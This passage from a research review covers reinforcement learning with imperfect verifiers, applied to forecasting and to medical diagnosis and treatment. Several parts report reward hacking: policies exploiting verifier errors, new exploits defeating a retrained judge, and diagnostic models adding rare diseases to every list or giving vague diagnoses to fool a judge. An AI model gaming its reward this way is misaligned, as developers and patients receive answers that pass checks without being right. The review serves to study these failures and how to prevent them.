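√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 180) ≈ 0.073

The 95% range for J is then roughly 0.56 to 0.84, which is precise enough to show that J is positive but not to track small changes. Sampling one answer from each of 200 questions is also better than sampling eight from each of 25, because a verifier that misjudges one answer to a question often misjudges the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between such errors, at which eight answers would give only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Experts also disagree with each other, so difficult cases need more than one marker.

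The developer should repeat the measurement at the end of training, because the policy's answers will have changed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong models. That study compared different models, and nobody has measured the same effect directly during training.

Between the two audits, a trusted second measure can reveal problems as they develop. For the diagnosis model, this could be its accuracy on 200 patients whom three cardiologists have diagnosed using a full set of tests. The developer must keep this measure out of the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit its mistakes too. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the developer should stop training and read the model's answers.

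### What the remedies achieved

Repairing labels should usually come first, and a small audit can show where to start. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The tasks with the most such answers tended to be the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives.

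If the error rates are known, a developer can also correct the training signal. One method replaces each reward r with:

(r − share of wrong answers accepted) / J

With this correction, an accepted answer in the worked example counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also amplifies noise when J is small, and it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. That assumption fails when labels follow the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on such labels and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true error rates.

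| Remedy | What it achieved in tests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels by hand | 5.7 to 12.1 points on database queries | Takes expert time for every case |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | May add false positives |
| Use a far more accurate verifier | 0.8 points in one study | Accuracy on a fixed test says little about exploitability |
| Correct the training signal | 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, up to 6.7 with reward models | Fails on labels that follow the model's mistakes |
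| Retrain the judge on known exploits | Prevented all eight collapses seen without it | New exploits still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Use a trusted verifier at every tenth step | Turned plateaus into delays | Did not prevent collapse |
| Use a trusted verifier at every second step | Prevented collapse | The policy often kept the exploitable habit alongside correct work |

The first row comes from Zhu and Kang, the last two from Egashira and colleagues, and the others from Gupta and Joshi's survey. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that had worked against all three kinds of error (random, systematic and exploitable). The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

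The last two remedies would be hard to use in a hospital. Egashira and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 256 answers each, so using the trusted verifier at every tenth step required 12,800 trusted verdicts, and using it at every second step required 64,000. Three cardiologists could not feasibly give that many verdicts, though a slow program or a larger model could.

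## Forecasting events

A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, without anyone marking it by hand. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. The bank's announcement is then enough to score that forecast and any others about the same decision, at no cost and without an expert's opinion. Few other professional judgements have such clear outcomes.

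Much of the research uses questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on public events. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 30 cents, bettors are collectively putting the chance at about 30%. Each question therefore comes with a strong forecast to compare the AI's with, as well as an outcome.

The developer writes a question, hides everything published after a chosen date, has the policy give several probabilities, and scores them with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The developer can wait for the outcome or use past events as if they had not happened yet. Most teams use past events because it is much faster, but treating them as future events causes many of the difficulties.

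### Writing questions that resolve

Nobody can score a forecast unless the question specifies the event, the deadline and the source that will decide the outcome. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) show a model forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model gradually lowered its estimate from 15% to 8%, then raised it to 75% when it found that the two countries were negotiating. But the rules required Trump to attend in person, so progress in talks held through mediators would not count, and the model submitted 20%. No such meeting took place.

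Markets supply a limited number of questions, so developers also generate them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and recorded the outcomes. The cutoff applies to the questions as well as the evidence, because a question's wording can reveal later events. For example, a question dated January about whether a minister will survive "the bribery scandal" reveals a scandal that has not yet broken. The second model never sees the forecasts, so the model being trained can't learn to persuade it, and the second model's mistakes mostly add noise to the training signal.

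Whether a question drops out of the data can also depend on its answer. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of December?" and 20 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. A developer who collects the resolved questions at the end of June will find about ten, all answered "yes", because no question can resolve to "no" until the end of December. A model trained on them would learn that such events always happen.

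*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by keeping only questions whose original closing date had already passed. It describes this step only for its test questions, so its training questions may still lean towards yes. *Future-as-Label* may also lean towards yes, because it discards questions that the second model cannot settle with confidence. A merger that happens makes headlines, but there may be no coverage to confirm that a merger didn't happen, so questions whose answer is no may be discarded more often.

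### Hiding what happened next

A model can score well on past events without forecasting anything. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In feature leakage, the material the model reads contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model's original training data included the outcome, so the model may remember it.

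Feature leakage is hard to prevent once a model can search the web, because an old article may contain a recent update. The article reader in *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents, rejects anything published after the forecast date, which works as long as the dates are right. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove pages and lines with later dates, and use a language model to look for undated pages and indirect giveaways.

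The usual protection against parametric leakage is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ended. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves the newest models with the least to train on, and suggests adding older events that models remember poorly, such as how two items compared on some measure.

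Despite these precautions, *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat tests on resolved questions as proof that AI matches the best human forecasters, partly because many of the papers that use such tests report leaks.

### A small model against the market

Turtel and colleagues trained a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment they added 100,000 generated questions. The test set had 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. They used OpenAI's o3 to look for test questions whose headlines gave away the answer, and removed them.

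Training used the Brier reward. An answer without a readable probability earned −1, the same as an answer that was certain and wrong. Forecasting papers usually report the Brier score without the minus sign, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
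| Trained on 10,000 questions (ReMax) | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions (GRPO without the division) | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The best version closed 0.025 of the original model's 0.064 gap to the market, or about two-fifths. Most of that improvement came from the 10,000 market questions. Adding the 100,000 generated questions and combining seven forecasts contributed only 0.009 in total. The lead over o1, a much larger model from 2024, is statistically significant but small.

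The market's forecasts were more accurate than the trained model's, but the model could still have made money by trading. In a simulation, it bought one share when its probability for an event was above the market price and bet against the event when its probability was below. It made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions priced near 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance. The simulation assumed that every trade went through within a cent of the last quoted price, which may be optimistic in a thinly traded market.

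### How dividing by the standard deviation bred overconfidence

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the difference between forecasts and can push a policy towards overconfidence, as the earlier example of patients returning to hospital showed. The table shows the effect on two pairs of forecasts for an event that happens.

| Forecasts | Brier rewards | Advantages without the division | Advantages with it |
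|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.72 | −0.0900 and −0.0784 | −0.0058 and +0.0058 | −1 and +1 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | −0.9025 and −0.0025 | −0.45 and +0.45 | −1 and +1 |

The division makes both pairs change the model equally, even though the first contains only a trivial difference of opinion and the second contains a serious mistake. Without the division, the second pair would have nearly 80 times as much effect as the first.

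Even a clearly overconfident forecast can win this way. If events happen 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.99 scores lower on average than a calibrated forecast of 0.90, because its rare misses are penalized so heavily. After the division, a miss loses no more than a hit gains, so the 0.99 forecast comes out ahead nine times for every time it falls behind.

Turtel and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the division, keeping the other settings identical. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model's output described it as very unlikely that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference, and gave a probability of 0.000. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since some events are nearly certain, but a probability of exactly zero is hard to defend for something that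 could happen.

Removing the division made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments, so for the larger experiment Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. With these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish became less common but did not disappear.

### Generated questions, live questions and learned search

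*Future-as-Label* used 5,120 questions, all of them generated, to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The reward was the logarithmic score, with forecasts limited to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty for any single miss below about 6.9. Training left out the division by the standard deviation. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211.

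The improvement is large partly because the untrained model did hardly better than always saying 50%. Its probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 22 percentage points on average, which alone adds at least 0.22² ≈ 0.05 to its Brier score. Rescaling those probabilities might therefore have produced much of the 0.068 improvement without teaching the model anything more about events. The study compared training with prompting and with combining seven forecasts, but not with rescaling.

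In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents only on events that had not yet happened, so the answers could not leak. Every evening at eight, their system gave an agent 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent searched the web and gave its probabilities. The following evening, a program looked up the answers, calculated the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days of training, the accuracy and calibration of three small models generally improved. However, all the saved versions forecast the same 500 questions on a single day, so one heatwave or market swing could have affected many answers at once.

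On average, 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no available outcome at the scheduled time, and the system dropped them. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some sources were late to report outcomes. If postponed events differ from the rest, the model learns from an unrepresentative sample, as it would if trained on questions that resolved early. FutureWorld also lets the agent visit prediction-market sites, so the agent could learn to look up the odds.

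Afifi and colleagues closed that route and trained an agent to do its own research on past events. It could make up to three web searches, read pages and fetch financial data before submitting a probability. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265, all of which had market prices between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. The agent scored 0.254 (lower is better), ahead of all four commercial models they tested. The best of those, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256.

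Both scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The market scored 0.189, so the questions were at least partly predictable. The lead of 0.002 is also well within chance, since the standard error with 265 questions is 0.15/√265 ≈ 0.009 if individual differences vary as much as in the earlier sample-size calculation. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the agent scored 0.274, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.281 and the market scored 0.232.

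Training did change the agent's behaviour. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it went from submitting a forecast 79% of the time to almost every time. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as better discipline. The agent may instead have learned that searching seldom helps, because the leak filters blocked many pages. That would be a bad lesson for live use, where no filter is needed.

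They also found that evidence matters more than training. Showing commercial models the market price improved their scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured. This is consistent with work they summarise by Jeen and colleagues, in which training raised a model's score by 7 points when it had research material to read and by 3 points when it didn't.

### Lucky outcomes and second passes

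A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's quality. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a forecast of 0.95 earns a higher reward than the accurate 0.30, and training reinforces all the reasoning behind it, including the errors that made the event seem almost certain. This luck averages out over many similar events, but Lee and colleagues are concerned that it may not for events with few precedents, such as presidential elections.

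One of their examples is a question from December 2023 about whether SpaceX would bring a spacecraft back from orbit by June. Suppose the answer depends on a test in February. If π is the chance that the test succeeds, β the chance of a successful flight after a good test and α the chance after a bad one, the right forecast in December is:

P = πβ + (1 − π)α

With illustrative values of π = 0.6, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, P is 0.56. The flight succeeded, so training on the outcome pulls the model towards 1, which is 0.44 too high. A market price of 0.50 would be a better label because it is only 0.06 too low. The average outcome of n flights has a typical error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / n), which falls below 0.06 at about 70 flights. Beyond that, the average has a smaller typical error than a market that is always 0.06 too low.

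Lee and colleagues favour market prices as labels for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. A model trained only on prices would struggle to outperform the market, so they also discuss combining the two. One such method, from Halawi and colleagues, counts any forecast between 60% and 75% as right if the market probability was 60% and the event happened.

Training on the same questions twice causes a different problem. On the first pass, the policy has no information about who won an election. By the second pass, the first update has pushed it towards the winner, and the forecast with the best reward is now 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they used each question once, in date order. A developer who runs out of forecasting questions therefore needs questions about new events.

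### AI forecasters in late 2026

In mid-2025, professional forecasters were still well ahead of AI. Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
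| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a true lead of 5 points for either team would also fit the data. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In a more open contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) cites this result in withdrawing a year-old claim that language models couldn't compete, but compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these bots.

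ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up around November. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because people and current systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with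 time.

Markets are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came close. The test slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one in their instructions. Even against the older price, three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

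Much of the models' skill on questions with a market price seems to come from the market. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without the price, they typically scored 51.5 on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and using the price alone as the forecast would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools and some are old, so the figures are weaker evidence about the best current systems.

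Some of those systems still make money. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Founders who lost money are probably less likely to talk about it. Such profits don't contradict the ForecastBench results, because a trader can choose which questions to bet on, whereas a benchmark scores every answer. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%, which is also where Turtel and colleagues' model made its simulated profit.

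Both people and AI systems have been weak at forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

AI has also had trouble with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Tests about a year earlier had found it significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought it still trailed the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what, because a bad economy can decide an election and continue after it. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.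 This lets them observe counterfactual outcomes, which they can't do with real events, but the results cover only the game.

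## Medical diagnosis and treatment

A heart ultrasound can check the 74-year-old patient's diagnosis almost as reliably as a forecast can be checked against what happened, but no comparable test exists for the choice of treatment. Answers to examination questions are the easiest clinical judgements to check, followed by diagnoses in published cases where the diagnosis was confirmed, then judgements in ordinary hospital records, and finally choices of treatment.

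### Examination questions

Multiple-choice medical questions are as easy to mark as school mathematics, and they can also be used to train a model that checks reasoning. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a question and a worked answer, search medical texts, and decide whether the reasoning contains an error. The reward was 1 if the model's verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a score for layout. Half of the worked answers were wrong, so a model that accepted every answer would have received only half the reward.

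The checker then helped choose among up to 32 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 32.0% on the MedXpertQA test, both relative to the model's score alone.

This kind of reward leaves out much of a physician's work, because the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and guaranteed that one of the options is right. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) adds that the best models have little room left to improve on these tests, and that the scores only loosely predict performance in real care.

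### Ranked lists of diagnoses

Published case reports usually end with a confirmed diagnosis, which a developer can hide from the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) used 959 reports in which a pathologist had examined tissue under a microscope. A model with 7 billion parameters first receives the patient's history and the microscope findings. It lists up to ten possible diseases, most likely first, and requests further tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

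The reward for a list depends on where the right disease appears:

r = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

Here i is the position of the right disease in the list, n is the length of the list, and τ controls how quickly the credit falls down the list. A list without the right disease earns 0. Hua and colleagues set τ to 0.8 when the policy has only the initial information and to 1.5 when it also has test results.

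The 74-year-old has heart failure. Suppose the policy lists heart failure, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, in that order. With τ at 0.8, the three terms in the denominator are 0.287, 0.082 and 0.024, which add up to 0.392 before rounding. The right disease is first, so the reward is 0.287/0.392 = 0.73. If heart failure had been third, the reward would have been 0.024/0.392 = 0.06.

| Position of the right disease | Reward with τ = 0.8 | Reward with τ = 1.5 |
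|---|---|---|
| Alone on the list | 1 | 1 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| First of five | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Third of five | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Not on the list | 0 | 0 |

When the right disease is ranked first, cutting the list from five diseases to three adds only 0.02 if τ is 0.8, but 0.06 if τ is 1.5. The lower value therefore suits a broad first list, and the higher one suits a short list made once the evidence is in.

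Hua and colleagues add 0.1 if a judge model finds that the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diseases. They subtract 0.5 for each formatting error and 0.3 for attempts to exploit the judge. Models had tried adding rare diseases to every list and giving vague diagnoses that fit many diseases. To catch vague answers, the judge also compares each diagnosis with the diseases that the original report considered and rejected, and does not count a diagnosis that matches most of those too.

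A less obvious weakness of the formula is that the list reward by itself favours a single diagnosis, even at the first stage. The credits for all the positions on a list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the diseases' probabilities and can't exceed the highest of them. If heart failure has a probability of 50%, pneumonia 20% and a clot 10%, naming heart failure alone earns 0.50 on average, while naming all three earns 0.41. In this example, the 0.1 for useful tests raises the longer list's reward to 0.51, just above that of the single diagnosis, assuming that a list of one disease can't earn the 0.1.

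In practice the lists stayed long. Hua and colleagues compared four versions of the reward on 386 new cases.

| Reward for the diagnosis | Right disease on the first list | Right final diagnosis | Average length of the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the disease is listed, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| Ranked, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
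| Ranked, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Supervised fine-tuning of a model of the same size did worse, at 49.6% for the first list and 30.1% for the final diagnosis. But some larger models were better at the final diagnosis without this training, and one with 32 billion parameters reached 48.2%. Language models marked these answers. A human expert who marked 50 of the cases got similar results of 68% and 34%.

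Training on these cases hardly changed the policy's MedQA examination scores, which went from 53.5% to 52.5% in English and from 82.8% to 82.9% in Chinese. These scores did not reflect the improvement in diagnosis.

Many reports lack the necessary test results, so a simulator given the correct diagnosis fills them in, using a table of how often each disease produces each result. An evaluation found 84.8% of its results correct. Hua and colleagues ran the simulator only before training, so the policy received its 0.1 reward for requesting tests that the judge rated as sensible, whether or not the results would have changed the diagnosis.

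### Rewarding the workup

A reward that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that such a reward can reinforce a procedure that would fail if the case were slightly different. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), Zhan, Jiao and colleagues therefore made most of the reward depend on obtaining evidence first.

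One study turned published reports of rare diseases into simulated consultations. The AI model, which has 8 billion parameters and can also read images, questions a simulated patient, chooses among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consults eight specialist departments and searches the medical literature. A consultation typically takes 20 to 30 decisions and ends with a diagnosis or a referral to a human.

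A judge model first compares the diagnosis with the reference. A full match counts as 1, a match on the core of the disease as 0.85 and a partial match as 0.50. The score is:

u = s / (0.3n + 0.7m)

Here s is the total weight of the matches, n is the number of diseases the policy named and m is the number in the reference. A score of 0.85 or more normally earns full credit, and any lower score earns nothing. If the patient has one disease, a core match therefore earns as much as a full match, and a partial match earns nothing. Naming the right disease along with a wrong one also earns nothing, because the score is 1/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.77. Half credit is possible only when medical databases strongly contradict the judge's verdict.

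The credit d, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, then goes into the reward for the consultation:

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90√c)

The coverage c is the share of the case's image-based records, such as scans and tissue slides, for which the policy has obtained a specialist's report.

| What the policy does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis with every report | 1.00 |
| Right diagnosis with a quarter of the reports | 0.55 |
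| Right diagnosis with no reports | 0.10 |
| Wrong diagnosis after a workup | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis without any workup | −0.05 |

The penalty for skipping the workup is small. A policy that guesses immediately and is right 60% of the time still earns 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04 on average. Guessing is unattractive mainly because the same accuracy with every report would earn 0.60.

Zhan and colleagues tested the trained policy on 2,500 cases.

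| Model | Right diagnosis | Right diagnosis with at least half the test findings | Full match only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B model before training | 16.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 18.8% | 9.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 22.0% |

The trained policy matched GPT-4o, a much older model, on ordinary accuracy and clearly beat it when diagnoses had to be supported by evidence as well as correct. It was worse than GPT-4o at naming the exact disease, possibly because the reward normally gave as much credit for a core match as for a full one. The main ablation experiments removed parts of the sampling and the training algorithm but kept the coverage term, so they don't show how much that term contributed.

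Two senior physicians reviewed 200 consultations that had ended in an accepted diagnosis, and none that had ended in a wrong one. They gave 83.0% of these consultations at least 4 out of 5 for grounding the diagnosis in evidence, and 67.0% at least 4 on all three of their measures. When the simulator deliberately supplied an image of the wrong body part, the fine-tuned model detected the error 73.3% of the time, but after reinforcement learning the policy detected it only 52.6% of the time.

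This reward limits the number of steps but doesn't otherwise penalise testing, and the policy's average workup grew from 10.2 steps to 17.8. Real tests cost money and can harm patients. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Those models weren't trained with this reward, but because it increases with every report, it doesn't encourage a policy to spend less.

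### Hospital records

Journals seldom publish an ordinary case of pneumonia or a case that nobody solved. Hospital records cover far more ordinary patients, but the diagnoses in them are less reliable labels, because physicians disagree and tend to order confirming tests only when they already suspect the disease.

Nagar and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital admissions. They cut each record at a random point, showed the policy what came before, and used the rest to grade its answers. They also removed diagnosis codes from the earlier part so the policy could not copy the answer. This kind of reward depends on whether the policy reaches the conclusion the hospital team later recorded, which may have been wrong.

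Records also contain only the tests that someone ordered, so a policy that gathers its own evidence may request a test with no recorded result. TrustMed-RL's simulator then replies that the test is unavailable, while Hua and colleagues' simulator generates a plausible result. A third simulator, in a study of colon cancer, returns the recorded item closest in meaning, so a question about an unrecorded allergy might return a list of medicines. With the first and third approaches, a policy can't learn the value of a test that the physicians should have ordered but didn't.

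### The treatment the patient didn't have

A patient's record shows what happened under one treatment and never what would have happened under another. Comparing different patients doesn't solve the problem, because physicians choose treatments for a reason. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mostly to its sickest patients:

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
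| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Patients given the drug die less often in both groups but far more often overall. A model trained without data on how ill each patient was would learn to withhold the drug. Adjusting for severity works here because the table records it, but, as with bail decisions, a patient's file may omit something that influenced the physician's choice of treatment, such as the patient's confusion. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they cover only some of physicians' decisions.

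Developers have tried three kinds of reward that work without the missing outcome.

| Response | What earns the reward | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the patient's condition | Survival, or measurements closer to normal | The record includes whatever influenced the physicians' choices |
| Check parts of a plan | Gathering relevant facts, and agreeing with the oncologist's treatment and reasons | The oncologist's plan was sound |
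| Write criteria from the later record | Proposing what the hospital team went on to do | If the patient did well, the team acted well |

### Rewarding survival or physiology

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The policies, which were not language models, chose doses and machine settings from hourly measurements and learned only from decisions clinicians had already made.

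The simplest reward was +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if not. Survival matters most, but it is little evidence of whether any one of dozens of decisions was right, because a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. Xu and colleagues also ignored deaths after discharge from intensive care, reasoning that the policy could not control them.

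A physiological reward, such as one based on a standard organ failure score, gives feedback every hour, but it can reward the wrong thing. If a policy receives a reward of 1 for each hour of normal blood pressure, a patient who stays stable in intensive care for 48 hours yields four times the reward of one who recovers in 12. Heavy drug doses can also bring measurements into the normal range while harming the patient.

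Xu and colleagues' own design, medR, rewards improvement and charges for treatment:

reward = γ × (health score afterwards) − (health score before) − λ × (intensity of treatment)

The health score measures how close the patient's key measurements are to normal, giving older measurements less weight. The discount γ and the penalty λ are constants. If a patient's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the hourly changes add up to about 0.3 however long it takes, so keeping a patient stable adds no reward. The score also shrinks with time, to discourage long stays. A language model writes many candidate rewards as programs, and Xu and colleagues select among them by checking them against survival, how recent the data are and how efficient the treatment is.

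Because a new policy can't be tried on patients whose care is over, Xu and colleagues estimated its results by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to act as the policy would have. Such patients can be rare. If clinicians had an even chance of matching the policy each hour, they would match it for ten hours in a row with only one patient in 1,024, or about seven of the 7,501 patients with sepsis.

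| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and physiology | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Higher scores are better, and Xu and colleagues describe medR's as 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% above the clinicians'. The percentages compare scores, not deaths, and the scores come from a separate reward that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. If that reward resembles medR's, the comparison favours medR. In dialysis, survival and medR have nearly the same score, with 95% intervals more than 30 points wide. Xu and colleagues say prospective testing and human oversight are essential before any clinical use.

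### Checking parts of a treatment plan

Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, published in October, don't try to estimate what a treatment would do. No time passes in their simulator, and no patient gets better or worse. The policy starts with a one-line summary of a real patient, asks for facts from the record, and recommends a first treatment. A judge model then gives it three scores from 0 to 5:

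R = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 × (any invalid request) − 0.4 × (no recommendation)

The information score measures whether the policy requested the facts needed for the decision without requesting too many. The treatment score compares the policy's recommendation with the oncologist's documented plan and gives substantial credit for equivalent alternatives. The reasoning score measures whether the policy connected the facts to the recommendation correctly. Scores of 3, 5 and 2, respectively, give a reward of 0.67. The same scores would give 0.27 if the policy made no recommendation, although a treatment score of 5 would then be unlikely.

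Chen and colleagues trained models on data from 665 patients and tested them on 142 others. The best version, based on a small Llama model, raised the average reward from 0.339 to 0.609, compared with 0.512 for GPT-5.2. It used a variant of GRPO that rescales each of the three scores separately before combining them. With ordinary GRPO, the reward reached 0.571.

About two-thirds of the trained policy's lead over GPT-5.2 came from making a recommendation on time more often. GPT-5.2 failed to make one in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for the trained policy, and this difference accounts for 0.4 × 0.157 = 0.063 of the 0.096 gap. The trained policy matched the oncologist's treatment more closely (3.45 against 2.70 out of 5), while GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher for information and reasoning.

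Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases in the same simulator. They averaged 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the trained policy, but they scored only 2.9 out of 5 for treatment. Either the simulator or the judge put them at a disadvantage, or good oncologists often choose differently from the colleague who treated the patient. If they do often choose differently, the policy partly learned one hospital's habits. The study used the same judging method for training and testing, and trained each version only once.

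### Criteria from the patient's later record

CLR-voyance uses more of what happened next. A language model reads the whole record, including the part that the policy can't see. It writes a question that the earlier part makes answerable, an answer that later events support, and a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The reward is:

r = (points for all criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive points), limited to between 0 and 1

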